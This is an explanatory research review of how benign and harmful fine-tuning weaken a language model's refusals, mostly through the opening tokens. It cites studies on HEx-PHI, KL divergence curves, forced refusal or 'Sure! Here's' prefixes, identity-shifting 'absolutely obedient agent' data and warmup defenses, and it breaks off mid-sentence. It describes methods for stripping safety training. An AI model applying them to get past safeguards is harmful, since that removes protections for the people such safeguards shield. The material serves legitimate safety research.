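# How deep into a response benign and harmful fine-tuning change a language model's safety

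## Refusals, fine-tuning and the divergence between two models

Before releasing a large language model, a company usually gives it safety training so that it refuses to help with things like fraud, malware or weapons. Companies and individual developers then often fine-tune the released model, which means training it further on their own data to adapt it to a task or a style of answer. Fine-tuning can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes when nobody intended that and the data contain nothing harmful.

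A refusal normally begins in the first few words of a reply, so researchers have asked whether fine-tuning weakens safety mostly in those words or also several sentences later. The answer affects how to defend a model, because some defenses protect only the opening, while others train the model to return to refusing after it has started a harmful answer.

### From a prompt to a refusal

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and computes again with the longer text as input. Write $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the response before it. The probability that a model $\pi$ gives to a whole response of $|y|$ tokens is then a product:

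$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, so an early token can change the probabilities of all the tokens after it. For example, natural English text that begins "Sure, here is" is much more likely to go on to help than text that begins "I cannot".

In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not refuse consistently. Safety training turns the base model into an aligned model, usually by combining two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own responses, a second model scores them by what people tend to prefer, and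 training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Meta released the base model Llama-2-7B and its aligned version, Llama-2-7B-Chat, in 2023. Both are small and old by now, but anyone can download them and read every probability they compute, which the makers of closed models rarely allow.

Supervised fine-tuning is also the method that customers most often apply afterwards. It takes pairs of a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$, and adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimize the summed negative log-probability of the target tokens, averaged over the dataset:

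$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

A target token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to this sum. One with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, more than forty times as much, so low-probability tokens dominate. The formula has no term for safety. The loss falls when the model matches the targets, and any change in its refusals is a side effect.

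### The discovery that harmless data can also erode refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed how large that side effect can be. The study used Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune by uploading a dataset.

To measure the damage, they built a benchmark now known as HEx-PHI. It has 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, such as malware, fraud and privacy violation, that the team drew from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. They left out a few forbidden uses, including medical diagnosis, because the models mostly complied with those anyway. GPT-4 uses the policy, the request and a scoring guide to score each response from 1 (the model declines or steers away) to 5 (it fulfills the request completely). The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of requests whose responses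 score 5. It also applies to models fine-tuned only on benign data, though some papers call it a harmfulness rate when no attack is involved.

The cut-off at 5 is strict, so a response with plainly prohibited content that doesn't quite serve the user's purpose scores a 4 and doesn't count as a success. To check GPT-4's judgment, four of the researchers scored 400 responses. Their agreement with GPT-4 on the full five-point scale was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.539 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). It rose to 0.792 when they only split responses into harmful and not harmful at a score of 3. Because ASR uses a cut-off of 5 instead, the higher figure isn't direct evidence that ASR is reliable.

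A cheaper method searches responses for stock refusal phrases, but it can mislabel a response as harmful when the model doesn't refuse yet still withholds harmful content. When asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote an article without refusing but concluded that no such link exists. The phrase search flagged the article as harmful, while GPT-4 gave it a 1.

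To test harmful fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues trained models for five passes over 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's ASR from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than twenty cents, while a hundred raised it to 91.8%. Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, which required only five updates of its weights, and to about 80% with fifty or a hundred. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept most of its general ability after training on the hundred examples, scoring 7.46 out of 10 on the MT-Bench test, compared with 8.00 before.

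Benign fine-tuning did less damage, but it did some in every case tested. One pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the ASR of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised their ASRs from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively. The starting rates differ between datasets because each came with its own system prompt. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage, but extra passes over Alpaca did not.

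Another dataset is hard to classify as either benign or harmful. Its ten examples contained no harmful content, but they taught the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and to open its answers with a set phrase of eager agreement. After ten passes over the data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ASR rose from 0% to 87.3%. Data that could pass a content filter can therefore do nearly as much damage as openly harmful data if they train the model to comply.

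The team suggested that benign data might have this effect because the model forgets its safety training as it learns something new, or because training for helpfulness pulls against harmlessness. Neither suggestion addresses where in a response the change occurs. Because the attack needed so few updates, they also remarked that safety training seemed to make only rather superficial changes to a model. Testing this idea requires a measurement at each position of the response, but ASR gives only one verdict per response.

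### Measuring the difference at one position

The usual tool is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Take two models $p$ and $q$, show both the same prompt and the same beginning of a response, and compare the probabilities they give to the next token. Their per-token divergence at position $t$ is

$$D_t=\sum_{v}p(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{q(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

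where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly, and it grows as $p$ puts probability on tokens that $q$ thinks unlikely.

A toy case shows the scale. Suppose that after some harmful request only two first tokens are possible, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. With the fine-tuned model as $p$, the aligned model as $q$ and natural logarithms,

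$$D_1=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx-0.294+0.805=0.511$$

Now suppose that ten tokens into a harmful answer, the next token is either "the" or "a". The fine-tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the aligned model gives them 0.72 and 0.28. The divergence is about 0.001, roughly a five-hundredth of the first divergence. Averaging the divergence at each position over many requests and plotting it against position gives a curve. If the curve starts high and drops quickly, the two models differ mainly in how they begin their responses.

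The order of the two models matters in the formula. Swapping them in the first example gives 0.368 instead of 0.511. By convention, $p$ is the model after training and $q$ is the model before training.

The measured divergence also depends on the text $y$, called the trajectory, which neither model needs to have written. Two models can agree closely along one trajectory and differ sharply along another. A curve for refusals therefore measures something different from a curve for harmful answers, even with the same pair of models.

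### How shallow safety training is

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, applied this measure to safety training, before any further fine-tuning. They argue that current aligned models have shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training changed the base model's behavior mainly in the first few tokens of a response and little after that.

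Aligned models often open their refusals with the same few words, called a refusal prefix. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with either "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT, another aligned model, opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

The next experiment used base models, which have had no safety training. Each model received a harmful request followed by a refusal prefix (the first words of a refusal), and only had to continue the text. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on HEx-PHI.

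| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Without a prefix, the aligned Llama scored 0% and the aligned Gemma 2.1%. The longest refusal prefix therefore makes a base model about as safe on this test as one that has gone through full safety training. This is because pre-training text contains many refusals, and people who start to refuse in that text seldom end up helping. Shorter prefixes leave the base models less safe than the aligned ones, and the base Llama still responded harmfully one time in six after "I cannot".

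This shows that safety training could take a shortcut by changing only the first few tokens and leaving the rest to pre-training. To find out whether it did so in practice, Qi and colleagues measured the divergence between the aligned and base models at each token position in a set of harmful answers. They used harmful answers because they wanted to know how the aligned model behaves once such an answer is under way. The answers came from a jailbroken copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned to remove its safeguards, which responded to all 330 requests. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over the later ones, which means that deep in a harmful answer the aligned model predicts the next token much as the base model does.

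If so, it should be easy to get an aligned model past its refusal. Researchers can test this by fixing the first tokens of the response and letting the model continue. In the preprint of the same paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 42.1% with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer in place, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the rise comes with the first 5 tokens, and going from 20 to 40 adds less than one percentage point. If the model had no safety left in its later tokens, the ASR would presumably have kept rising. Some of the other 43% of responses may be late refusals and some may be clumsy answers that scored below 5, but the ASR doesn't distinguish them.

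Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that 25 tokens of a harmful answer also cut refusals from about 100% to below 10% in open models newer than Llama-2, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Some evidence hints that safety training affects more of a response than the refusal prefix. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counts, at each position, the tokens to which the base model still gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. The count was higher in adversarial safety contexts than in benign ones at every position, and the tokens included harmless words of style and structure. This suggests that safety training had changed the general manner of writing, but incompletely. However, the count is hard to interpret because probabilities sum to one, so if two models differ at all, each must give some tokens a higher probability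 than the other does.

How far into a response safety training changes a model also depends on what developers train the model to write first. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a defense in which the model assesses the conversation before committing to a decision. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. The safety-relevant change is concentrated where the model makes its decision, which in an ordinary chat model is in the first few words.

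### Why safety training stops early

Developers trained only the opening unintentionally, an outcome Qi and colleagues attribute to the examples that ordinary safety training provides. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates responses written by people, who begin with the refusal when they demonstrate one. They don't write part of a harmful response and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from its own responses. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the scoring model to penalize, so training changes little about how it would continue after one.

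An extreme case from the preprint makes the problem plain. Split a harmful answer $h$ into its first token $h_1$ and the rest, $h_{>1}$:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,\,h_1)$$

If training drives the first factor to 0, the whole answer has probability 0, even when the second factor is 1. The model then appears perfectly safe in any test that lets it choose its own opening, but it completes the harmful answer every time if $h_1$ is put in place by other means. This motivates the proposal to add recovery examples, in which a response begins harmfully and then turns to refusal.

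Two papers from 2026 try to express this account mathematically. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) analyze what a model learns when it trains on a whole refusal. After "I cannot", the base model already gives high probability to something like the rest of the refusal. High-probability tokens add little to the loss or to the gradient, which training uses to update the weights. The learning therefore concentrates on the tokens that start the refusal. They prove that, in an idealized case where the base model becomes almost certain of each next token after some point, the later positions contribute almost no gradient at the start of training.

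Real models only approximate this. Lyu and colleagues used 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave each token in those responses. For both kinds of response, the probabilities rose steeply after the first positions and then leveled off. The researchers treat this result as a softer version of their assumption, and argue that a probability of around 0.5 for one exact token is already high in open-ended text. At 0.5, a token still adds 0.69 to the loss, so the model still learns from later refusal tokens, though less than from early ones.

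Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, treats training that scores whole responses for harm. Let $h_t$ now stand for the harm to expect from the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that position $t$ contributes to the gradient of expected harm only through the covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)$$

averaged over the ways the response may have begun. In words, a position matters to training only so far as the choice of token there changes how harmful the response will turn out. Suppose every response that opens "I cannot" ends harmlessly and every one that opens "Sure" ends in harm. Then the opening settles the score, no later choice can alter it, and the later positions contribute exactly zero. Young calls the last position that still matters the harm horizon, and concludes that better optimization of the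 same objective would not make the alignment any deeper.

The theorem is correct, but how widely it applies depends on two conditions. First, the horizon falls early only if the early tokens of the model's own responses determine whether those responses are harmful. If the model sometimes changes course halfway through a response, there would still be a training signal at that point. Second, the further claim that later positions stay near the base model assumes that each position has its own parameters. A real language model uses the same weights at every position, so an update driven by the first token can also change the fortieth. The measured curves suggest that this effect is modest in safety training.

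If safety training is shallow, meaning that a model's refusals depend mostly on the opening tokens of its response, then fine-tuning that changes those tokens should be enough to remove the refusals, and harmful and benign data might do this in the same way. But harmful fine-tuning might also change how the model behaves later in a response, because it trains the model on harmful answers from the first token to the last.

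## The view that both kinds of fine-tuning mainly change the opening tokens

One view is that harmful and benign fine-tuning both weaken a model's safety mainly by changing the opening tokens of its response, though by different amounts and at different speeds. This would explain why a few updates are enough to make a model unsafe.

The main evidence comes from the paper that introduced the concept of shallow safety alignment, in which Qi and colleagues examined how fine-tuning affects each token position.

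### Harmful data

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in batches of 64 on the same 100 harmful requests with compliant answers as the 2023 study. At each position in the response, they recorded the loss on the target token, the size of that loss's gradient, and the fine-tuned model's divergence from the aligned one.

The loss, the gradient and the change in token probabilities were all largest at the first few tokens. The loss is high there because the aligned model assigns high probability to openings like "I cannot", and the training answer begins differently. The loss is much lower at later tokens, where the aligned model's predictions are similar to the base model's. A high loss produces a large gradient, and after a few updates the probabilities of the first tokens had moved much further from the aligned model's than those of later tokens.

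Safety fell sharply at the same time, with the ASR rising from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. A full run of 25 passes over the data ended only slightly higher, at 88.9%.

To get the divergence curve, the team had the fine-tuned model answer the HEx-PHI requests, then compared it with the aligned model at each token of those answers. After six updates, most of the answers are harmful. The curve therefore shows where the aligned model would have chosen different words in responses that the fine-tuned model actually gives, and these differences are mostly at the start.

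The first token shifts in the same way in newer models. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a filter that removes dangerous examples from fine-tuning data. To justify its design, they tracked the most probable first token in responses to harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it was "I" every time for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and about 85% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B. They then trained the models on 100 examples from a harmful dataset and a set of dialogue summaries. "Sure" became the most probable first token for almost all requests within 10 to 15 updates for Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and within 20 to 25 for Llama-2.

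That run used both kinds of data, so it can't separate their effects. A smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separates them by training on a single example each time. It measured the gap between the logits of "I" and "Sure" (logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). One harmful example shrank the gap sharply, while one benign example hardly changed it. Evidently, it takes more than one benign example to change the opening tokens.

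In another test, Hu and colleagues rewrote every harmful training answer to begin "I can help with this." If the model only copied the first word of its training answers, "I" should have gained at the expense of "Sure". The logit of "Sure" still rose significantly on harmful requests, so the training had made agreement more likely, whatever the wording. This fits the view that the decision to comply happens at the first token. But a change that carries over from one phrase to another might also carry over from one position to another, and a first-token measurement would miss that.

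Hu and colleagues also report that ASR starts to rise just as the gap starts to shrink. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they count every response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so their ASR mostly measures how responses open.

### Benign data

For benign fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues used two task datasets. SQL Create Context pairs questions with database queries, and SAMSum pairs chat conversations with short summaries. Neither has anything to do with harmful requests. Yet the gradients were again much larger at the first few tokens than later, and again the damage came early in training:

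| Training data | ASR before | After 10 updates | After more than 600 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Create Context | 1.5% | 13.6% | 14.9% |
| SAMSum | 1.5% | 22.1% | 25.5% |

About 90% of the total rise for SQL and about 86% for SAMSum came in the first ten updates, which make up less than 2% of the training.

Qi and colleagues attribute the large gradient at the first word of a chat summary to the model's earlier training. Llama-2-7B-Chat learned to open its answers to ordinary requests with stock friendly phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" and to assign them very high probability. Task datasets leave these phrases out. A SQL answer, for example, starts directly with the query, to which the model assigns a very low probability as an opening, so the loss is high and the update is large.

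They hypothesize that as the model learns to drop the friendly opening on ordinary requests, its first-token probabilities also change on harmful requests, where it used to produce the refusal prefix. The training data contains no harmful requests, so nothing in it corrects the error.

This account rests on measurement for harmful fine-tuning but not for benign fine-tuning. For benign data, the paper plots gradient size on the task data, not divergence from the aligned model. It doesn't show how the resulting models differ from the aligned model on a harmful request, at the opening or anywhere else. The large opening gradients are linked to the loss of safety by timing, since safety falls during the same few updates in which those gradients are largest. This suggests that benign fine-tuning also weakens safety through the opening tokens, but a model changes in many ways during its first ten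 updates, and when safety falls during training doesn't establish which part of the response changed.

### Divergence after benign training

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) aimed to find the examples in ordinary datasets that do the most harm to safety. They took the difference between a model's average internal activations on compliant responses and on refusals to the same harmful requests, and called it the compliance direction. They then scored each training example by how far its response lies along that direction.

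The scores predict damage well. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 7.9% on HEx-PHI. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples from Dolly raised it to 65.5%, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones lowered it to 1.4%. The high-scoring examples were typically long answers to open-ended questions, and the low-scoring ones were typically short answers to closed tasks such as classification.

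Zhang and colleagues then computed the per-token divergence from the aligned model on HEx-PHI. Models trained on high-risk examples diverged significantly, most visibly in the first tokens, while those trained on low-risk examples stayed close to the aligned model. So when benign data damage safety, they seem to change the model's behavior mainly in the opening tokens, as harmful training does.

This is the most direct support for the view from benign data, but it has some weaknesses. The description of the measurement names HEx-PHI but doesn't specify which responses were used to compare the models, so it's unclear how closely the curve matches the harmful one from Llama-2. The comparison is between two kinds of benign data and includes no harmful fine-tuning run. Some of the high-risk examples are only loosely benign, such as one that explains how to fake a fever to get out of school.

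In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also argue against relying on the opening tokens. A rival selection method, Bi-Anchoring, ranks examples by the gradients of only the first ten response tokens. With Llama-3.1 and Alpaca, fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples it rated most dangerous raised the HEx-PHI ASR to 11.4%, compared with 22.4% for those chosen by DataShield, which averages over the whole response. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the signals responsible for the damage often lie deeper in the training answers. However, Bi-Anchoring uses gradients and DataShield uses activations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the whole response. Even if their conclusion is right, a long training answer could still do its damage at the first token of the model's later responses. The divergence curve shows only where the influence appears in the model's output, not where it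 originates in the training text.

### What happens at the first position

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, examined the first response position in more detail. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, and its ASR on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Training on Dolly instead raised it to 66.9%. Using 5,000 Alpaca examples rather than 100 did not increase the ASR further (71.2%), similar to the early plateau in the SQL and SAMSum runs.

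They also made two versions of the model with extra safety training, one using 256 examples and the other about 10,000. Both started at an ASR of 0%. For the version trained on about 10,000 examples, they measured a refusal margin at the first position of the response to a harmful request. This margin is the highest logit among a set of refusal tokens minus the highest among a set of compliance tokens. It was positive before the benign fine-tuning and negative after it. The fine-tuning had not erased the refusal, since the refusal tokens still gained strength from layer to layer, but the compliance tokens gained more.

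In one causal test, Guo and colleagues copied the aligned model's internal state after the last layer, at the first position, into the fine-tuned model, and this restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost nothing happens between the last layer and the logits, so copying that state practically copies the aligned model's first-token prediction. The test confirms that fine-tuning changed this prediction, but it doesn't show that the rest of the response stayed the same.

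If benign fine-tuning had changed only the opening tokens, restoring the old opening should restore the old safety. Starting each response with "I'm sorry" cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000 safety examples, almost exactly as this view predicts. In the version with 256 examples, however, the ASR fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%. Even the base Llama-2-7B responded harmfully only 14.4% of the time after "I apologize", though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and judges differ. An apology is also a weaker commitment to refusing than "I cannot". Still, 34.9% is hard to explain if the later tokens had not changed.

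Another finding from the same study fits the view better. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the ASR back to 0% after the 100-example run, and fifty were enough after 5,000 examples. A model that had lost its safety behavior throughout the response would presumably need more safety examples. However, the original Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Training this harsh clearly changed more than how responses begin, even if changes to the opening account for most of the lost refusals.

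### Why learning concentrates at the opening

The early peak follows in part from the arithmetic of the loss. Let $z_i$ be the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ its probability, and $k$ the target token. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_k)}{\partial z_i}=p_i-\mathbb{1}[i=k]$$

where the last term is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the target's logit goes up and the others go down.

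If the aligned model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.01, the gradient on that token's logit is $0.01-1=-0.99$. The gradients on the logits of all other tokens in the vocabulary sum to $+0.99$, with most of that on the token the model had rated most likely, probably "I". For a token in the middle of the answer with a probability of 0.98, the gradient is $0.98-1=-0.02$, about one-fiftieth the size.

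This pull's effect on the weights also depends on how strongly the logits at that position respond to a change in the weights. If that response is similar at both positions, the effect on the weights also differs fifty-fold.

However, a harmful answer has hundreds of later tokens, and their small pulls can add up. Suppose 300 later tokens each have a probability of 0.98. If they all pushed the weights in the same direction, their combined pull would be $300\times0.02=6$, six times that of the first token. If their directions were unrelated, they would mostly cancel and leave about $\sqrt{300}\times0.02\approx0.35$. Real answers lie somewhere between, and they also contain many tokens with probabilities well below 0.98. A plot of gradient size by position therefore shows that the first token has the largest single pull, but not that the first few tokens outweigh all the others combined.

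The peak also shrinks as training proceeds. Once the model has learned the new opening and gives it a probability of 0.98, that token's influence on training is fifty times weaker than before, and training shifts to the tokens the model still predicts badly. This matches the ASR's jump and subsequent leveling off. A long run could therefore alter later tokens that a short run barely changes.

Lyu and colleagues extend their result about the start of safety training to the updates that follow. If the base model gives every late token in the training responses a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions with respect to the weights is smaller than

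$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the logits respond to the weights. The first update therefore barely changes the late probabilities. The assumption still holds after it, with a slightly larger $\epsilon$, and the argument repeats for the next update. After a fixed number of updates, the model's predictions at late positions are still within a chosen distance of the base model's, provided that the learning rate is low enough. The permitted rate falls as the number of updates grows. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to prefer one response over another.

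With $\epsilon=0.02$, the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 0.2. With $\epsilon=0.5$, it is 1, and the bound no longer restricts anything, because the step from logits to probabilities can never contribute a factor larger than 1. Yet 0.5 is about the level that Lyu and colleagues count as high in real text. So the theorem explains why learning should favor the opening when late tokens are nearly certain, but it can't be used to determine how strong this effect is in real models.

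*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* gives a related account, in which the training signal weakens over the course of the response and leaves safety training incomplete for later tokens. One proposed reason is that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which supposedly dilutes their gradients. The other is that early tokens feed into every later prediction, so the parameters that shape them receive signals from many terms of the loss.

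The first reason is doubtful. In a transformer, the design behind all these models, a prediction at position 200 passes through exactly as many layers as one at position 1, and each layer can draw directly on any earlier token. The second reason correctly explains why the computation at early positions gets a lot of feedback, including from errors on late tokens, but not why the loss at early positions should produce the larger gradients.

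If low probability causes the early peak, the peak should disappear when the training answers begin the way the model expects, but if position causes it, the peak should remain. The explanation of the SQL and SAMSum results depends on low probability being the cause, since it attributes the results to a mismatch between the expected and actual openings. A simple test would be to add the model's own friendly phrases to the start of the answers in the task data.

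Both accounts describe safety training, so applying them to later fine-tuning is an inference, and it is better supported for harmful data than for benign data. An aligned model, like a base model, already predicts the later tokens of a harmful answer fairly well, but safety training has made the opening tokens far less probable. The contrast between early and late tokens should therefore be even sharper in harmful fine-tuning than in safety training.

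For benign data, whether large gradients are limited to the opening tokens depends on the task. A database query is highly predictable once it has begun, but the later tokens of a long answer to an open-ended question are much less predictable and could also produce large gradients. DataShield ranks these long answers as the most dangerous examples.

### The effect of a gradual start

If benign fine-tuning damages safety through oversized early updates, smaller early updates should prevent the damage. The learning rate scales every update, and a warmup raises it gradually from a low value over the first steps. Qi and colleagues used a warmup with constrained fine-tuning, their proposed defense. To find out how much of the benefit came from the warmup alone, they also tried a ten-step warmup with standard fine-tuning. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

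| Training data | Standard | With warmup |
|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| "Absolutely obedient agent" examples | 79.5% | 44.8% |
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% |

The gradual start removed nearly 90% of the safety damage from fine-tuning on SAMSum and SQL, without reducing performance on those tasks. It had no effect on the damage from harmful examples, and an intermediate effect for examples that train obedience without harmful content.

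The benign result is good evidence for the hypothesis about friendly openings. After the ten warmup steps, the model went through hundreds of updates at the full learning rate on the same data and stayed nearly as safe as before, so the amount of training was not the problem. A natural reading is that the model learned the new way of opening in small steps, and the gradients were no longer large by the time the learning rate was high. The loss of refusals was a side effect of the first few updates, and the model could learn the task without it.

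Harmful examples are different because they train the model to comply with harmful requests, and a warmup only delays that learning by a few steps. This would hold whether the model learns to comply through the opening tokens or throughout the response, since a warmup shrinks the updates from all positions alike. For the same reason, the benign result doesn't prove that changes to the opening tokens caused the loss of safety. AdamW, the training algorithm in these runs, scales each update by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes. That estimate is poor at the very start of training, and developers commonly use a warmup to limit the harm this does at any position.

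Results on other models support the idea that the safety damage from benign fine-tuning depends heavily on how the training is done. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on the same datasets, without any defense and at a quarter of the learning rate used for Llama. SAMSum raised its ASR only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while harmful examples raised it to 81.6%. When Guo and colleagues repeated their 100-example Alpaca run with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, the ASR ended at 2.4% instead of 75.4%.

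Gentler training doesn't always preserve safety, though. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA version reached 44.8%. The DataShield models were also trained with LoRA, with a warmup over the first tenth of training, but 1,000 high-risk Dolly examples raised the ASR of Llama-3.1 to 65.5%, and an unfiltered sample of 10,000 raised it to 59.7%. These datasets pair general requests with compliant answers, so they may teach compliance much as the obedience examples do, but less directly.

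Benign fine-tuning therefore seems to damage safety in at least two ways. Narrow tasks can accidentally remove the refusal prefix, and broad instruction data can also make the model more compliant in general. A gradual start mostly prevents the first problem but doesn't reliably prevent the second. The view that fine-tuning mainly changes the opening tokens best fits the accidental loss of the refusal prefix. It is less certain for data that teach compliance, and least certain for harmful examples, where the model trains on hundreds of harmful tokens after the opening.

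## The view that harmful fine-tuning also changes the later tokens

In a second view, both kinds of fine-tuning still change the opening tokens most, and gradients still concentrate there early in training. But in this view, harmful fine-tuning also changes what the model writes later in the response, while benign fine-tuning mostly doesn't.

The two views are hard to tell apart in ordinary use, because a model that has stopped refusing rarely starts a refusal, so researchers rarely see how it would continue one. The predictions differ only when a researcher starts the model's response with a refusal. If harmful fine-tuning also changed the later tokens, harmful content should often follow that refusal.

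These tests use an enforced opening. The researcher fixes the first tokens of the response, or has another model write them, and the fine-tuned model continues. Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *No, of Course I Can!* after several kinds of fine-tuning, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an aligned model from Meta.

### Two routes to a harmful response

A model can reach a harmful response by starting a refusal and then abandoning it, or by opening in some other way. Let $H$ mean that the response is harmful and $R$ that it begins with a refusal, with every probability conditional on a harmful request. Then

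$$P(H)=P(H\mid R)\,P(R)+P(H\mid \neg R)\,P(\neg R)$$

where $\neg R$ means that the response doesn't begin with a refusal. The term $P(R)$ describes the opening tokens. The two conditional terms, $P(H\mid R)$ and $P(H\mid \neg R)$, describe what the model does after them. Fine-tuning that changed only the opening would lower $P(R)$ and leave both conditional terms alone.

Kazdan and colleagues estimated each term on 300 HEx-PHI requests. For $P(R)$, they let the model answer freely and had a GPT model judge whether the response began with a refusal. For $P(H\mid R)$, they fixed the opening as "I'm sorry I cannot" and judged the finished response. For $P(H\mid \neg R)$, they did the same with "Sure! Here's". They trained each fine-tuned model for one pass over about 5,000 examples. The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

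| Fine-tuning data | Harmful when answering freely | Opens with a refusal | Harmful after "I'm sorry I cannot" | Harmful after "Sure! Here's" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 90.67 | 3.67 | 87.0 |
| Ordinary answers that open with eager agreement | 56 | 13 | 3 | 86.3 |
| Identity-shifting | 73 | 17.3 | 5 | 87.3 |
| Harmful | 96 | 3.7 | 78 | 97.3 |

Identity-shifting data train a model to call itself obedient, as the ten "absolutely obedient agent" examples from 2023 did, but this dataset has thousands of examples.

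The results of fine-tuning on the two datasets without openly harmful content match the first view's prediction almost exactly. The share of responses opening with a refusal fell from 91% to under 20%, but neither conditional rate moved by more than two percentage points. Once these models had started a refusal, they completed it about as reliably as the aligned model.

Harmful training reduced the opening refusals further, to 11 of the 300 requests, and also changed the text that followed the opening. After a forced refusal, the model produced harmful content 78% of the time, compared with 3.67% before training. After "Sure! Here's", the rate rose from 87% to 97.3%, so harmful training removed about four-fifths of the cases in which the aligned model had avoided harm after that opening.

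The 78% is also far above the rate for a model with no safety training. When Qi and colleagues started the base Llama-2-7B's response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the model responded harmfully only 2.1% of the time. If harmful fine-tuning had only removed the safety training, the result should have resembled a base model. The 78% comes from Llama-3, and the studies used different judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 75 percentage points. Harmful training seems to have overridden a pattern that the model learned in pre-training.

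The answers used in harmful fine-tuning don't start with refusals, so it isn't obvious why the training should change what a model writes after one. One likely reason is that the model can draw directly on the request at every position of its response. Training on whole harmful answers strengthens the link between harmful requests and harmful content at hundreds of positions, and this link may outweigh a few words of refusal. Ordinary data contain few or no harmful requests, so training on them provides much less opportunity to strengthen the link.

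### Why the deeper change is invisible in ordinary use

With the values for the harmfully trained model, the identity gives

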